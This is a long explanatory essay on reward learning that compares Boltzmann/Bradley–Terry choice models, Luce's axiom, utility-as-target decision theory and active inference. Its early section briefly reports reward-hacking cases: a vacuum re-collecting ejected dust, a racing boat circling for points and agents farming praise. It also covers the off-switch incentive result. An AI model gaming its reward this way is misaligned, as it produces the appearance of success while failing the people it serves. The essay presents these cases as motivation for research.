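# Inferring human intent from demonstrations and feedback: do probabilistic models of feedback do without a numerical reward?

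## Rewards, likelihoods and what is in dispute

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer what a person wants a machine to do from the person's behaviour, such as the examples they give, the result they pick from a pair, or when they switch the machine off. The oldest part of the field is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome or course of behaviour a real number, with higher numbers for those more wanted, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in this form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now commonly go through a related process in which people compare pairs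 of answers and a network learns from their choices to score answers that nobody has compared.

Most of these methods model the probability that a person would give a particular response if they wanted a particular thing. They use this model to infer what the person wants from the response. Researchers disagree about whether such a model is a reward function in another form or can express something that no reward function can. They disagree partly because the question of whether a model does without a numerical reward combines several questions.

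### Why infer at all

The obvious alternative is to write the reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how this goes wrong. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she rewards the robot for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward function doesn't cover. The terrain classifier gives meaningless output, so the reward for crossing the lava is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

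Another problem is reward hacking, where the machine finds an effective but unintended way to score. For example, a vacuum cleaner ejects its dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game goes in circles picking up points and never finishes the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which the machine exploits a bug in its surroundings, though it says the boundary is fuzzy. Only a flawed reward is a reason to learn the reward instead of writing it, because a bug has to be fixed either way.

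Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that even a written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants. In their model, the better the behaviour a rule produces in the places a designer has in mind, the more likely she is to write it. Alice had not considered lava, and a rule that penalises lava produces the same behaviour on her lawns and paths as a rule that ignores it, so her writing one is no evidence against the other. A robot that reasons like this stays uncertain about lava and, if it also plans cautiously, goes round it. In their simulated grid world, the robot crossed the lava when it took the written reward literally, but not when it treated the reward as evidence.

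### Likelihood and posterior

A demonstration is behaviour that shows what a person wants done, whether or not they intend it to. Feedback is any response to a machine's behaviour that gives information about what is wanted. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses "feedback" for six types of human input, including a rating from 1 to 10, a comparison between two stretches of behaviour, a correction that improves on something the machine did, and a description of which features of a situation are good or bad. A trajectory is a whole course of behaviour, such as the path a robot takes across a room. A policy is the rule, often a probability distribution, that a machine uses to choose its actions or answers.

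To learn from feedback, the machine needs rival hypotheses about what the person wants and a likelihood for each one. The likelihood is the probability, according to the model, of the observed feedback if the hypothesis is true. It is easy to confuse with the posterior, which is the result of the learning and gives the probability of each hypothesis given the feedback.

Suppose a household robot offers its owner two routes to the door, one around the rug and one across it. If the owner wants the rug kept clean, they will pick the route around it with probability 0.75, since people sometimes slip or are in a hurry. If the owner doesn't care, they will pick it with probability 0.5. The robot starts by treating these two hypotheses as equally likely, and the owner picks the route around. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.5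 × 0.5 = 0.25, and then divides each result by their total, 0.625, so that they add up to one. The probability that the owner wants a clean rug rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second choice of the route around would raise it to about 0.69. If the owner had first picked the route across the rug, the probability would have fallen from 0.5 to a third.

### Reward-rational choice

For a way to calculate the 0.75, most of this literature now cites the formalism in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which was put forward to bring many kinds of feedback under one formula. The paper starts from the observation that people constantly reveal what they want, often without meaning to. Somebody who turns a robot off in a panic gives it information about what to avoid in future, as does somebody who lines up their shoes by the front door. Jeon and colleagues treat each such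 act as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. To apply this idea to a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to supply two things.

The choice set is the set of options the person is assumed to have been choosing among. Sometimes it is explicit, as when a screen shows two videos. More often it is implicit and can be wrong, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong choice set can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. The choice set matters even for plain instructions. A robot that stands still fully complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A model can infer this only if its choice set includes the instructions the person could have given but didn't.

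The other is the grounding, the rule that translates a piece of feedback into the machine behaviour it stands for. This rule is necessary because the formalism assigns rewards to trajectories, not to sentences or button presses. For example, the grounding translates "avoid the rug" into the paths that keep off the rug, which do have rewards.

With both in place, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of a choice:

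P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person took, r is the reward function under consideration, ψ is the grounding, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. Each option's weight is the exponential of β times its reward, and its probability is its share of the total weight. When an option stands for several possible trajectories, its reward is their average reward. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person is assumed to choose the higher-reward option. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the person picks at random at β = 0, picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 per cent at β = 3, and always picks it in the limit as β grows. In that limit, the choice becomes an inequality in which the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every option the person passed over.

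For two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores, each multiplied by β. The owner's probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of three to one, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. The clean-rug hypothesis therefore implies a difference of about 1.1 between the routes' scaled scores, and the indifferent hypothesis implies a difference of zero.

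Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents an older derivation from the economics of choice, in which independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each option's reward and the person picks the option with the higher total. The formula also assumes Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer.

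Learning works as in the rug example, but the hypotheses are reward functions. The posterior for each reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the choice under that function. If several pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, so a demonstration on Monday and a stop on Friday can both inform the same estimate. The full calculation is usually impractical because it has to cover every possible reward function. In practice, researchers approximate it or keep only the reward function that makes the data most probable.

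### Four kinds of behaviour, one formula

A comparison is a simple case because the choice set is just the two trajectories shown, and each stands for itself. Jeon and colleagues illustrate it in a small grid world where a robot must reach a goal near a rug. If the person prefers the path that goes around the rug, and β is very high, this rules out every reward function that makes walking on the rug good. The choice gives no information about the value of the goal, because both paths end there.

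A demonstrated trajectory again stands for itself, but the choice set is implicit and consists of all the trajectories the person could have shown. A single demonstration is therefore much more informative than a single comparison. In the same grid world, it also rules out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad, because many of the paths the person did not take never reach it. The model must then sum over an enormous set of paths that nobody wrote down. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, break the demonstration into a sequence of choices between single actions, each weighted by the long-run reward that follows from it.

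A correction needs a nontrivial grounding, meaning a rule for which trajectory each possible correction stands for. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm a few centimetres to the left in mid-movement. The choice set is every push they could have given, and each push stands for the robot's original trajectory, smoothly deformed to pass through the new point while keeping its start and end. Larian and colleagues use a simpler version that compares only the corrected trajectory with the original. The same push can therefore have two different likelihoods, depending on which options the modeller assumes the person had.

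Jeon and colleagues treat switching the machine off as a choice between two options, pressing the button or doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing the button stands for the trajectory so far, followed by staying put until the end. A press then becomes a comparison in which the person preferred stopping there to letting the robot continue. This reading comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which presents a small formal model of a human and a robot. Its main result is that a robot uncertain about what a somewhat rational human wants has a positive incentive to leave the switch working, because the human's decision to use it carries information the robot lacks.

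Recent work still uses this approach, with variations. Larian and colleagues model all their feedback within the reward-rational choice framework. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, credit Jeon and colleagues with the unifying perspective and keep the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons, but give stops their own likelihood. The chance that the supervisor intervenes at each moment rises with the machine's accumulated shortfall from the best it could have done. This models a supervisor losing patience rather than comparing two trajectories, but a hidden reward function still determines the shortfall. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decision-making and lets β vary with the expected reliability of each answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, gives every feature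 in every question its own β, set to zero where the robot assumes the person was not attending to that feature.

### Whether the number is still there

The rug update used only the starting probabilities and the likelihoods 0.75 and 0.5. Those likelihoods could have come from a reward function or from a table compiled by watching how people behave, and Bayes' rule would have returned 0.6 either way. This leaves room for a probabilistic model of feedback with no reward in it, an idea that was debated before the formalism existed.

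*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed that a game-playing program should treat a trainer's "right" or "wrong" as a label on the action it had just taken. Other methods turned such remarks into positive or negative rewards, whose size somebody had to tune by hand. The new method needed only q, the probability that a label is correct about whether the action is optimal. If several actions in a situation may be optimal, the probability that a particular one is optimal is qᵈ / (qᵈ + (1 − q)ᵈ), where d is the number of "right" labels it has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. With q = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, that probability is about 0.94.

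In the review exchange that NeurIPS made public, one reviewer objected that computing d from the labels in effect converts them to values. The authors replied that d serves to estimate how likely an action is to be right and never enters the program's calculations as a utility. The reviewer had a point, because the formula can be rearranged into the Bradley–Terry curve, with d in place of the reward difference and the logarithm of q/(1 − q) in place of β, so d behaves like a score. The authors also had a point, because d counts evidence. It grows each time the trainer repeats the same remark, even though repetition doesn't make the action any better. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) draws the distinction well: in its model, actions differ only in how likely they are to be the correct one, not in how correct they are.

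Loftin and colleagues also had evidence that treating feedback as a number loses information. In 125 of the training sessions in their online studies, trainers rewarded correct actions and mostly ignored wrong ones. In 93 they responded to both, in 6 they mainly punished, and in 3 they hardly responded at all. When a trainer mostly rewards, silence suggests that the action was wrong. With one set of parameters used to simulate such trainers, silence has probability 0.86 after a wrong action and 0.14 after a right one. A method that scores silence as zero, or skips it, misses this evidence. In an earlier paper, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues report that 53 per cent of sessions with a probabilistic learner ended with a fully correct policy, against 17 and 19 per cent for two learners that counted feedback as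 plus or minus one.

This is good evidence against treating the feedback itself as the reward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) adds that doing so often creates loops in which a machine can collect praise repeatedly. But the evidence does not count against a hidden reward that explains the feedback, which Jeon and colleagues propose. For tasks with many steps, the earlier of the two Loftin papers itself assumed that the trainer was teaching the best policy for one of 192 candidate reward functions. The paper called these "a syntactic convenience, not a requirement", though whether that is true depends on the question being asked.

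The question may be whether each option can be given a score from which the model's probabilities follow, which is a question about representation. Some sets of probabilities cannot be represented this way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the odds are three to one for A over B and three to one for B over C, they must be nine to one for A over C, and people's answers may not fit that pattern.

Even if a numerical reward exists, the feedback may not determine it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that the likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves it unchanged. Zeng and colleagues state that in general no unique reward function fits preference data best, and that fixing the reward of one reference action can remove the ambiguity.

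A further question is whether the machine needs a score to choose its actions. Griffith and colleagues multiplied the action probabilities from the trainer's labels by those from the program's own experience, and picked actions from the result. The program's experience included a reward, but the trainer's part of the calculation did not. Jeon and colleagues mention methods that compute a policy directly from comparisons without recovering a reward function. Someone could consistently hold that a score always exists and that no machine needs to compute it.

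People defend four views of how probabilistic models of choice relate to numerical rewards. The first is that such a model restates a reward function, since the scores can be recovered from the odds. The second is that a likelihood is more general than a reward function, and can express patterns of preference that no single score per option reproduces. The third is that the score is unimportant compared with the model's assumptions about how people choose: what their options were, how noisy their choices are and what they think they are judging. The fourth, held by some philosophers and decision theorists, is that what a person wants is not a quantity, so a model that represents it as one is wrong, with or without probabilities.

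## The view that the probabilities restate a reward

Suppose a model gives the probability of every choice a person might make but doesn't specify a reward. If its odds are consistent in a certain way, we can compute a score for each option from the probabilities alone, and those scores reproduce every probability in the model. People who hold the first view conclude that such a model contains a reward, whether or not its designer wrote one down.

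The way the odds have to fit together is Luce's choice axiom, which takes its name from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

### From odds to scores

Under Luce's axiom, someone who picks tea three times as often as coffee when a café serves only those two should keep that ratio when it adds juice, although they may pick both less often. The derivation also requires every option to have a nonzero chance of being picked.

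Any option can serve as the reference, z. Every other option x has a weight v(x), equal to the odds of choosing x over z when only those two are available. The reference has weight 1. Because no probability is zero, every weight is a positive number.

Suppose the person is offered the reference z and two other options, x and y. By the axiom, the odds against z are still v(x) for x and v(y) for y, so the person chooses x over y at odds of v(x)/v(y). Removing z does not change those odds, so they also hold when x and y are the only options, and by the same reasoning they hold in every larger set that contains both.

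In any set S, then, the probabilities are proportional to the weights. They also have to add up to one, which leaves only one possibility:

P(x from S) = v(x) / Σ v(y), with the sum running over every option y in S.

The last step is to define r(x) = ln v(x). Each weight is then exp(r(x)), and the formula becomes the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

Choosing a different reference option w would divide every weight by v(w), which subtracts ln v(w) from every reward. The probabilities fix the ratios between the weights, so they fix the reward up to an added constant. A modeller who prefers another value of β can divide all the rewards by that value and get the same probabilities.

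Suppose a person prefers A to B 75 per cent of the time and B to C 75 per cent of the time. The odds are three to one for each pair, so if C has weight 1, B has weight 3 and A has weight 9. The scores are the natural logarithms of these weights: 2 ln 3 (about 2.2) for A, ln 3 (about 1.1) for B and 0 for C. The odds of A against C must be nine to one, so the person must prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time, even though nobody has asked them about that pair. Offered all three at once, they would choose A about 69 per cent of the time, B 23 per cent and C 8 per cent.

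The derivation uses only how often the person chooses one option over another. It does not assume that they have a reward in mind or are trying to maximise anything, so it is hard to avoid the conclusion by describing the model differently. If the rest of the model obeys the axiom, a designer who writes "the person picks A over B with probability 0.75" has fixed the difference between the scores of A and B, even without using the word "reward".

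The axiom is a strong assumption. Ten options have 45 pairwise probabilities, and without the axiom each could take any value. With it, all 45 follow from just nine independent differences between the options' scores. Defenders of the view can count this as a merit, because it lets a machine predict comparisons that nobody has made. But if people turn out to prefer A to C only 75 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits.

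### What a reward model learns from comparisons

The same algebra applies to reward models, the networks that learn to score a chatbot's answers from people's comparisons. Training adjusts the scores until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, redescribed this procedure without starting from a reward. They suppose that the annotator, the person who compares the answers, has an "implicit preference distribution" p\*, which assigns a probability to every possible output. The annotator then prefers A to B with probability

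p\*(A) / (p\*(A) + p\*(B)).

This is Luce's rule for two options, with the weights rescaled to sum to one over all outputs. The idea comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers have made people part of a sampling algorithm. The algorithm proposes a new item, the person chooses between it and the current one, and over many rounds the chosen items become samples from the person's distribution.

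Dumoulin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if the annotator chooses by this rule, and every pair of outputs has some chance of being compared, then the training loss is lowest when exp(r(x)) is proportional to p\*(x). The best reward model is therefore the logarithm of the annotator's preference distribution plus a constant. This follows because two scoring functions that give the same probability for every pair must also give the same difference in score between any two outputs, so one function equals the other plus a constant.

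They also tested this in a simulation where the outputs were numbers between −10 and 10. The simulated annotator's distribution had a narrow hump around −2.5, with two fifths of the probability, and a wider one around 2.5 with the rest. The researchers drew 32,768 random pairs, simulated the annotator's choice for each, and trained a small network only on which number was chosen from each pair. When they took the exponential of the network's scores and rescaled the result to a total of one, they recovered both humps almost exactly.

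The simulation had plenty of data for a one-dimensional problem, and the theorem assumes unlimited data. The researchers later used the same number of comparisons in an experiment on language, which is much harder. The sentences had up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 30,000, so the comparisons covered almost none of the possible sentences. The researchers say it is an open question why training on comparisons works as well as it does for language models.

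p\* can differ from the distribution of answers that the annotator would give if asked to write them, as an example in the same paper shows. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so long sentences tend to have much lower probabilities than short ones. The researchers trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as p\* for a simulated annotator. Choosing by Luce's rule, this annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97 per cent of the time, although the model almost never wrote a short sentence. When the researchers divided each sentence's log-probability by its length before comparing, the figure fell to about 5 per cent.

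This correction is one case of a family of choice rules that Dumoulin and colleagues propose. In each of them, the probability of preferring A to B is the Bradley–Terry function of Ω(A) − Ω(B), where

Ω(x) = f(x) · ln p(x) + g(x), with f(x) always positive.

Luce's rule has f = 1 and g = 0, and the correction for length sets f to one divided by the number of tokens. Every rule in this wide family gives each output a single number, Ω(x), and makes the choice depend only on the difference between two such numbers. This supports the first view, because the researchers had to change how the preference distribution relates to people's choices but could keep one score for each output.

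### When comparison data fit a score

Dumoulin and colleagues begin with an assumption about the annotator. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the dataset. Each record in it consists of a context, such as a question put to a chatbot, together with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For a given context, let P(y, y′) be the frequency of records in which y is the preferred answer and y′ the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences in the data exactly when there is a positive function h such that

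P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair of answers that the data compare. The function h does the job of Luce's weight v, and its logarithm is the score. The condition concerns only frequencies, so it makes no difference whether the comparisons came from a careful expert, a bored crowd worker or another AI system.

It is difficult to check such a condition directly when there are millions of possible answers, but Pukdee and colleagues connect it to how people collect the data. Suppose that, for each context, the preferred answer comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected answer comes independently from another, p₋. Then the Bradley–Terry model fits, and the score is

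r(y) = ln( p₊(y) / p₋(y) ).

An answer has a high score if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones.

The scores from the earlier example can arise in this way. Suppose A, B and C are equally common among the rejected answers and make up 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 of the preferred answers. The ratios p₊/p₋ are then in the proportion 9 to 3 to 1, so A beats B 75 per cent of the time, as before. The same scores also arise if the rejected answers are 10 per cent A, 10 per cent B and 80 per cent C, and the preferred answers are 45 per cent A, 15 per cent B and 40 per cent C. Here C is nearly as common as A among the preferred answers but still has the lowest score, because it is eight times as common as A or B among the rejected ones. The score therefore restates how common an answer is among the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, and its frequency among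 the preferred answers alone is a poor guide to its score.

A partial converse also holds. If the preferences in a dataset fit the Bradley–Terry model, then some pair of independent distributions would have produced the same preferences, even if the actual data did not arise that way. Dependence between the preferred and rejected answers is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the model is wrong. The paper's example of such dependence is a dataset in which someone makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

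Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no score fits the data, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, and weight each pair by how often it appears. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 75 per cent of the time, and each pair appears equally often. The closest model predicts about 68 per cent for A over B, 68 per cent for B over C and 82 per cent for A over C, so all three predictions are wrong. If the comparison of A with C appears ten times as often as each of the others, the predictions become about 64, 64 and 76 per cent. The scores therefore depend on how often researchers ask about each pair, even when the person's preferences stay the same.

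To simulate such a misfit, the researchers constructed two sets of preferences over 16 items, one that fits the Bradley–Terry model and one that does not, chosen so that the same scores came closest to both. They trained networks on increasing numbers of comparisons. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the intended ones in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where the model fitted and 6.6 where it did not. More data cannot remove the part of the error that comes from the misfit.

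Training a reward model produces a score for every answer, whatever the data look like, so defenders of the first view cannot treat a working reward model as evidence that a person's preferences fit one. Their evidence has to come from the probabilities themselves.

### The same translation in decision theory

Decision theorists had already found that they could replace a numerical measure of value with a probability. They started from expected utility theory, which deals with choices between gambles. A utility function gives each prize a number, and a gamble's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the prizes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. Unlike in Luce's theory, the person always takes the gamble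 with the higher expected utility.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, pointed out that a utility function can be read as a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that an uncertain quantity is at or below a given value. If utility is rescaled so that the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, it rises from 0 to 1 as prizes improve, just as a cumulative distribution function does. U(x) can then stand for the probability that an uncertain target is at or below x, meaning that the prize x meets the target. If the target is statistically independent of the gamble, the gamble's expected utility equals its probability of meeting the target.

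Suppose that prizes run from €0 to €100 and that a person's utilities are 0 for €0, 0.4 for €20, 0.8 for €60 and 1 for €100. They can have €60 for certain, or toss a coin for either €100 or €20. The certain €60 has a utility of 0.8 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the person takes the certain €60, even though the coin toss also pays €60 on average.

We can also describe the same person as having a target that they are unsure of. The target is €20 or less with probability 0.4, above €20 but no more than €60 with probability 0.4, and above €60 but no more than €100 with probability 0.2. The certain €60 meets the target with probability 0.8. On heads, the coin toss gives €100, which is sure to meet the target, and on tails it gives €20, which meets it with probability 0.4, so the toss succeeds with probability 0.7. Both descriptions produce the same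 numbers and the same choice, as they would for any other gamble over these prizes.

The two descriptions explain the person's caution differently. In terms of utility, each extra euro is worth less than the one before. In terms of targets, a low target is more likely than a high one, so a modest sum will often meet it and there is less reason to gamble for a large one. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare the cautious person to somebody who believes in Murphy's Law. In their reading, the target is the result of a rival gamble, which the person expects to turn out badly.

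Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, in which the probabilities are the person's own beliefs instead of given facts about a lottery. They prove that if someone satisfies these axioms, nobody can tell from that person's choices whether he or she is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They also note that Savage's theorem establishes only that a suitable function exists, and that calling it a utility function is an interpretation.

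Reading utility as a probability is less strange than it sounds, because a textbook method of measuring utility already produces one. To find a person's utility for €60, an analyst looks for the probability p at which the person would be equally happy with €60 for certain or a gamble that pays €100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p is 0.8, the analyst records a utility of 0.8. The target adds an event to which this probability refers, namely that €60 meets the target. It also explains why differences between utilities are meaningful even though the person only ever has to judge whether one prize is better than another. A prize either meets the target or doesn't, and its utility is the probability that it does.

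Proponents of the first view can use this result against people who say they assign no values and only want the best chance of reaching their target. If the target is independent of the outcome, these people have a utility function anyway.

Without independence, the argument is weaker. Bordley and LiCalzi describe an investor whose target depends on inflation. A return of 5 per cent may be enough when inflation is low and too little when it is high, so no single number can represent the value of that return. A defender can reply that the options need a fuller description, with one number for each combination of return and inflation. This works, but Bordley and LiCalzi point out that the investor must then compare utilities across different states of the world, which they consider harder than naming a target for each state. Castagnoli and Li Calzi go further and let the target change with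 the gamble on offer. For example, a person might revise their target after seeing how good the gamble is. Such choices can violate expected utility theory, so the target model is more general than that theory in this respect.

A weakness of the target model is that it is unclear what the target is supposed to be. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations: what the person would get by walking away from the decision, a threshold for ruin that the person knows only roughly, and what somebody in the person's position could fairly expect. They admit that they find none of these completely convincing.

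Luce's theory and the target model also relate the number to probability in different ways. In Luce's theory the reward is the logarithm of a weight, and the probabilities describe how often the person chooses each option. In the target model the utility is itself the probability that an outcome is good enough. Jeon and colleagues use one reward function in both roles, since their formula averages the reward over the trajectories an option may stand for and then applies the Boltzmann model to the result. In the earlier example, B scores ln 3, halfway between C at 0 and A at 2 ln 3. If this score is the logarithm of a weight, B gets 23 per cent of the choices when all three options are on offer. If it is a utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B has a 50 per cent chance of meeting the target. Even if every reward restates some probability, one has to know the theory of choice to say which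 one.

### Goals as prior probabilities

Active inference is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, closely associated with Karl Friston, that describes goals as probabilities from the start. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with reinforcement learning. An active inference agent has a model of its surroundings and prior probabilities for what it will observe, with high probabilities for the outcomes it prefers. It chooses actions that it predicts will lead to outcomes matching these priors and reduce its uncertainty about the world. Any reward is treated as another observation, which the agent may or may not prefer.

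Sajid and colleagues present this as a fundamentally different objective from maximising reward, but concede that the distinction is in one sense false, because a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a prior preference "or vice versa". They add that the logarithm is defined only up to an added constant, the same freedom that Luce's axiom leaves.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the two kinds of agent do the same thing. They start with a reward R(s) for each state s of the world and define the preferred distribution as

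C(s) = exp(β · R(s)) / Σ exp(β · R(s′)).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with states of the world in place of options. In the simplest case, where the agent can observe its current state, it picks the actions for which the predicted distribution of future states has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from C. As β grows, C concentrates on the states with the highest reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a sequence of actions that minimises the divergence also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied possible futures.

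That result concerns fixed sequences of actions. If an agent can change its plan as events unfold, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead. This version rates an action by adding up the merits of all the plans that begin with it, including plans that the agent would later have good reason to drop. A newer version, called sophisticated inference, works backwards from the end and assumes that the agent will act well at each later step, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both proofs take the limit of large β and assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the world. At smaller values of β, matching a distribution and maximising a reward can lead to different actions.

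These proofs support the first view, though less strongly than they may appear to, because the preferences in them come from a reward. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) is better evidence because it starts with preferences. It compares four ways of writing the preference distribution for simulated agents crossing a three-by-three grid. Some agents had a preferred square for each step of the route, and others had only the final goal. The preferences also differed in whether they put nearly all the probability on one square or spread it over several.

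All ten agents with a definite preferred square at every step reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. The performance of agents that had only the final goal dropped sharply around the fiftieth of 200 episodes. After that, in most episodes, at least 60 per cent of them reached the goal. But these agents learned more about the grid and found all six routes to the goal. The paper compares the intermediate goals to reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a machine towards its goal, and concludes that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. If so, writing goals as probabilities does not avoid the difficulties of writing a reward by hand. An engineer who forgets about lava when writing a reward function would presumably also forget it when listing preferred states.

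In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) object that the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, has no adequate notion of utility. According to this principle, brains work to reduce error and uncertainty in their predictions. Some of its proponents have suggested that this makes a separate idea of value unnecessary, because a valued state is just one that the organism expects to be in.

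The objection is that people often value what they do not expect. Cancer is very unlikely in a routine screening test, yet doctors want a test that seldom misses it, even if it gives many false alarms, because a missed cancer can kill the patient. People have fought for political ideals that they knew they had almost no chance of achieving. When someone chooses between a familiar, decent restaurant and a new one that may be terrible or excellent, the principle supports both choices, since the new restaurant offers more information and the familiar one carries less risk of a wrong prediction. One could say that the person expects to have eaten good food, but calling the food "good" reintroduces utility. Hemmatian and colleagues also consider the reply that "expecting" has a special meaning here, and answer that this would make the theory nearly impossible to test.

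Hemmatian and colleagues explicitly exempt models that add a preference distribution as a separate ingredient, so their objection does not undermine the equivalence that Da Costa and colleagues proved. It does show that the probabilities in such a model cannot be ordinary forecasts. A patient's preferred distribution may give "healthy" a probability of nearly one while the patient correctly believes that they are probably ill. The two sets of probabilities must have different sources, and a defender of the first view will say that the preferred one comes from a utility function. Hemmatian and colleagues propose a formula with separate terms for utility and prediction error, whose weights researchers would estimate from behaviour.

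### Which is more basic

People who reject the first view usually accept all the mathematics. They reply that even if a reward and a set of probabilities can each be computed from the other, this does not show that the reward is more fundamental. Several of the researchers who proved the equivalences make a similar point. Dumoulin and colleagues respond to the slogan that a language model is secretly a reward model by saying it is "perhaps equally fair to say" that a reward model secretly learns the annotator's preference distribution. Bordley and LiCalzi regard the choice between utilities and targets as a "question of convenience". Torresan and colleagues suggest that whether one speaks of rewards or preferences may matter less than how an agent uses them.

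To show that the reward is more basic than the probabilities, a defender needs some further difference between them. The stability of the score does not supply one, because the odds are equally stable. Suppose that a fourth option, D, joins A, B and C, and that it is exactly as good as A. The probability of choosing A falls from 69 per cent to 41 per cent, while A's score stays at 2 ln 3. A defender could conclude that the score describes A itself, whereas the probability depends on the menu. But the odds of A against B also stay at three to one, and odds express probabilities just as percentages do. The score is stable only because the axiom keeps these odds fixed.

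Another possible difference is that rewards can exist where matching probabilities do not. Infinitely many options can all have the same reward, but no probability distribution can give each of them the same positive probability. Castagnoli and Li Calzi encounter a version of this problem with utility functions that increase without limit, for which there is no proper distribution of targets. They answer that any realistic set of prizes has a largest and a smallest member. Conversely, if a person always chooses A over B, the probabilities are well defined, but the odds are infinite and no finite difference in reward can produce them.

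The first view is easier to defend if it claims less. Where people's choices obey Luce's axiom, anyone who has the probabilities can recover the reward by taking their logarithms. This refutes the claim that a probabilistic model always does without a numerical reward. It gives no reason to think that the person or the machine has the reward first and derives the probabilities from it, and it does not apply to choices that break the axiom.

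## The view that a general likelihood says what no single score can

A reward can always be recovered from choices that obey Luce's axiom, so people who hold the second view look at choices that break it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a learned preference model, unlike a reward model, can capture any property of people's preferences that its training data contain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly objects that the usual formulas for turning scores into probabilities rule out cycles of preference in advance, although people's feedback may contain them.

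### From one score to a cycle

Suppose again that a person prefers A to B 75 per cent of the time and B to C 75 per cent of the time. The model needed to describe this person depends on how often they prefer A to C.

If the answer is 90 per cent, the Bradley–Terry model fits, as in the earlier example.

The Bradley–Terry model fails at 80 per cent, but scores still work. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a different curve turns a difference of 1 into 75 per cent and a difference of 2 into 80 per cent. The curve only has to keep rising and treat the two options alike, so that equal scores give 50 per cent. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) defines a utility function in this general way, as one for which a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when the utility of a minus that of b is at least as large as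 the utility of c minus that of d. The idea comes from the study of perception, where researchers treated differences that people notice equally often as equal.

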